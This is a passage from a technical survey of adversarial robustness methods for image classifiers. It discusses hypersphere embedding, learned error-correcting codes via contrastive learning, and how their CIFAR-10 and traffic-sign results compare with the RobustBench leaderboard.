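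One possible reason is that cosines are too small to work well as logits in a cross-entropy attack. Suppose the true class has a cosine of 0.50, the closest wrong class 0.49 and the other eight classes −0.10. A softmax without the scale $s$ gives the closest wrong class only 18% of the probability assigned to wrong classes. The attack then mostly raises the scores of classes it is unlikely to reach. Multiplying the cosines by 10 first increases the closest wrong class's share to 98%. In the paper's formulas, the scale appears in the training loss but not in the attack. The margin loss would avoid the problem without scaling.

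Hypersphere embedding adds very little training time. It added about six seconds to an 11-minute run of a fast form of adversarial training and raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 46.40% to 52.55%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two penalty terms based on the angles, because ordinary adversarial training does not use them.

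### Codes learned from data

In *Contrastive ECOC*, which appeared in August 2025, Chou and Chen let the network learn its own code. They start with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered versions of the same picture similar outputs and different pictures dissimilar ones. The training has three stages:

1. Train a feature extractor and a layer that outputs a codeword, with a penalty when two positions of the codeword behave alike across a batch.
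2. Average the codewords of each class over a set of labeled images, and use the averages as the code.
3. Train the network further to match the codeword of the right class and to stay away from the others.

A second version recomputes the code after every batch and also pushes the two most similar codewords apart. A third keeps the second version's final code fixed and trains a new network from scratch.

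The averages are lists of real numbers rather than bits, and the classifier compares its output with them by cosine similarity. Despite its name, the method is therefore closer to class centers on a sphere than to a binary code that can correct a known number of errors.

| Model, on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.27 | 4.63 | 0 |
| Contrastive learning without a code | 90.07 | 19.96 | 0.06 |
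| Learned code | 90.10 | 39.81 | 2.40 |
| Code updated in every batch | 90.28 | 40.77 | 3.21 |
| Learned code, network retrained | 84.28 | 21.94 | 14.51 |

The first two versions lose almost all robustness under PGD, though they keep about 40% under the single-step attack. The third keeps 14.51%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the paper gives neither the bound nor the number of steps. The attacks were also not adaptive. The class probabilities come from a softmax over unscaled cosines, so a cross-entropy attack could have the same weakness here as it does against hypersphere embedding.

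Chou and Chen also say that their learned codes outperform manual and random ones, but their table of results includes neither, so it doesn't support this. On German traffic signs, contrastive learning without a code kept 7.76% accuracy under PGD, more than the first two coded versions. The third kept 12.96%, but its clean accuracy fell to 57.85%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. Chou and Chen suggest combining their codes with adversarial training in future work.

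### Comparison with the leading networks

CodeSOTA, an unofficial website, lists three CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracies of 71.1%, 70.7% and 66.1%. The list is incomplete, so the best result may be higher. All three results come from very large wide residual networks, which normally end in a linear layer and a softmax.

The methods further down the leaderboard also mostly change the training. Carlini's *Initial Query* includes an older copy of the table, in which the entries around 30th place have 58% to 60% robust accuracy. These methods use unlabeled or generated images, filter the training data, give some images more weight, or perturb the network's weights during training. One of them, an 18-layer network trained with 100 million generated images, reached 58.50% robust accuracy and 87.35% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 15 points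 higher than that of adversarially trained MMC under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is also higher.
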